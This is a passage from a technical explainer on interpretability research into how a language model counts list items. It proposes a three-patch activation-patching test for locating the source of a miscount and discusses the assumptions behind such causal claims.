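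To find the count inside Qwen, Hasani and colleagues copied the vector for a single token into an otherwise empty counting prompt and recorded the number the model gave. This method uses no trained regression, which could compute the count itself instead of reading it from the vector. The count for each part was clearest at that part's last item and last comma, and it restarted after each bar. Setting the vectors at these two tokens to zero made the model much less likely to write the correct partial count.

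The researchers also tested how the model adds the partial counts. Suppose it has written 7, 4 and 8 for one list, which add up to 19, and 5, 6 and 3 for another, which add up to 14. If the researchers swap the vectors for the second partial count between the two lists, the totals should become 21 and 12.

In such tests, the original total became very unlikely after the swap. The alternative total became much more likely, but its probability was typically only about 5 per cent. The model evidently uses these vectors when it adds, although the swap was better at removing the old answer than at producing a new one. The swapped vectors include the one at the written number, so the test is better evidence of how the model uses its written partial counts than of a hidden counter.

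Every item in these lists was the same noun, so the model had nothing to classify. For the fruit question, the partial counts would also depend on which words the model had classified as fruit.

### Three patches for one wrong answer

An evaluator could combine these methods to find out why the model answered 2 to the fruit question. This requires a second run on the same seven words in which the model labels every word correctly and counts 3. If the model answers directly, running the same prompt again won't help, because identical text produces essentially identical activations. The evaluator could instead change the wording before the list, for example by adding a definition of fruit, and pad the shorter prompt so that the list stays in the same position.

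The evaluator then makes three separate patches, each time starting again from the original faulty run:

1. **Item states:** copy the vectors at the seven words from a layer where they show whether each word is a fruit but the model has not yet combined them.
2. **Counter state:** copy the vectors that hold the running count. With written reasoning, these may be at the end of the last line of the list. For a direct answer, the evaluator first has to find them.
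3. **Answer state:** copy the vector at the token just before the number, from a late layer.

The earliest patch that changes the answer to 3 indicates where the error arose:

| Answer after item patch | Answer after counter patch | Answer after answer patch | Likely source of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | Recognition |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | Aggregation |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | Carrying the count to the answer, unless the counter patch missed the count |
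| 2 | 2 | 2 | Writing the number, unless the patches did not work |

If only the answer patch corrects the count, the evaluator has learned little, because a late answer patch should correct almost any earlier error. If the item patch changes the answer to 4, the original run probably contained two errors that partly cancelled each other out.

If the item patch fails but the counter patch works, the model may have made a recognition error as well as an aggregation error. The evaluator can test this by copying the item states from the faulty run into the good one. If the answer falls from 3 to 2, the faulty item states are enough to cause the error.

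This design suits prompts where the question comes before the list. If the question comes after the list and the text before it is unchanged, the vectors at the words are the same in both runs, so the evaluator would have to patch the later step that selects the fruits, perhaps through the filter heads.

### Checking what a patch has changed

The vector at "grape" might hold a running count of 3 as well as the information that a grape is a fruit, in which case a successful item patch would repair aggregation too. The evaluator can test for this by taking the vector from a list in which "grape" is the fifth fruit. If the model answers 3, the patch has probably supplied only the category, but if it answers 5, the patch has supplied a count.

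The counter and answer patches need a similar check, because 3 may be a common answer when something disturbs the model. The evaluator can patch in states from runs with other counts. A counter state from a list with five fruits should change the answer to 5. Putting the faulty run's own vectors back should change nothing.

A patch can also fail because other parts of the network compensate. Shan and colleagues disabled up to 64 of Qwen's retrieval heads, and the model still found the next record in at least 9 of 10 cases. With 128 disabled, it succeeded in 4 of 10. When they disabled smaller groups, some of the remaining heads increased their attention to the correct record, though they did not test whether this maintained accuracy. An evaluator who patched only a few heads might wrongly conclude that retrieval did not contribute to the error.

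Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should state the assumptions behind such causal claims and test at least one of them. For activation patching, they list three. In the fruit test, these would be:

- The patched vectors cover every route by which the step affects the answer.
- The patch does not activate another route that the faulty run never used.
- A change in the answer reflects a change in the step under study.

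The second assumption can fail even when a patch has the predicted effect. Lin and Liu cite work by Makelov and colleagues, who found that patching a direction in the activations can produce the expected behaviour even if the model doesn't normally depend on that direction. In the fruit test, an item patch could therefore make the model answer 3 through a route that played no part in its original answer of 2.

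Lin and Liu examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. They also reported no such section in a second sample of 30 papers, but the coders saw only basic details such as titles and abstracts, so this result can't show what the full papers contained.

### What researchers have tested on real miscounts

None of the counting studies described above applies all three patches to a model's own miscounts:

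| Study | What it tested | What is missing for a diagnosis of real miscounts |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and Chang | Patches at shapes and at the CLS token | The model made no errors |
| Shan and colleagues | Patches at records, written lines and the answer | Answer patches used only correct runs, and the other patches did not single out miscounts |
| Hasani and colleagues | Swaps of partial counts | The lists involved no recognition |
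| Garcia | Probes and retraining on wrong answers | No patches from a correct run at each step |

Biran and colleagues patched real failures, but they used questions that combine two facts, and their back-patching took no vectors from a correct run. Like their method, the three-patch test requires the correct answer, in this case to select the faulty and correct runs and to judge the results. It can help explain errors an evaluator has already found, but it can't detect new ones.
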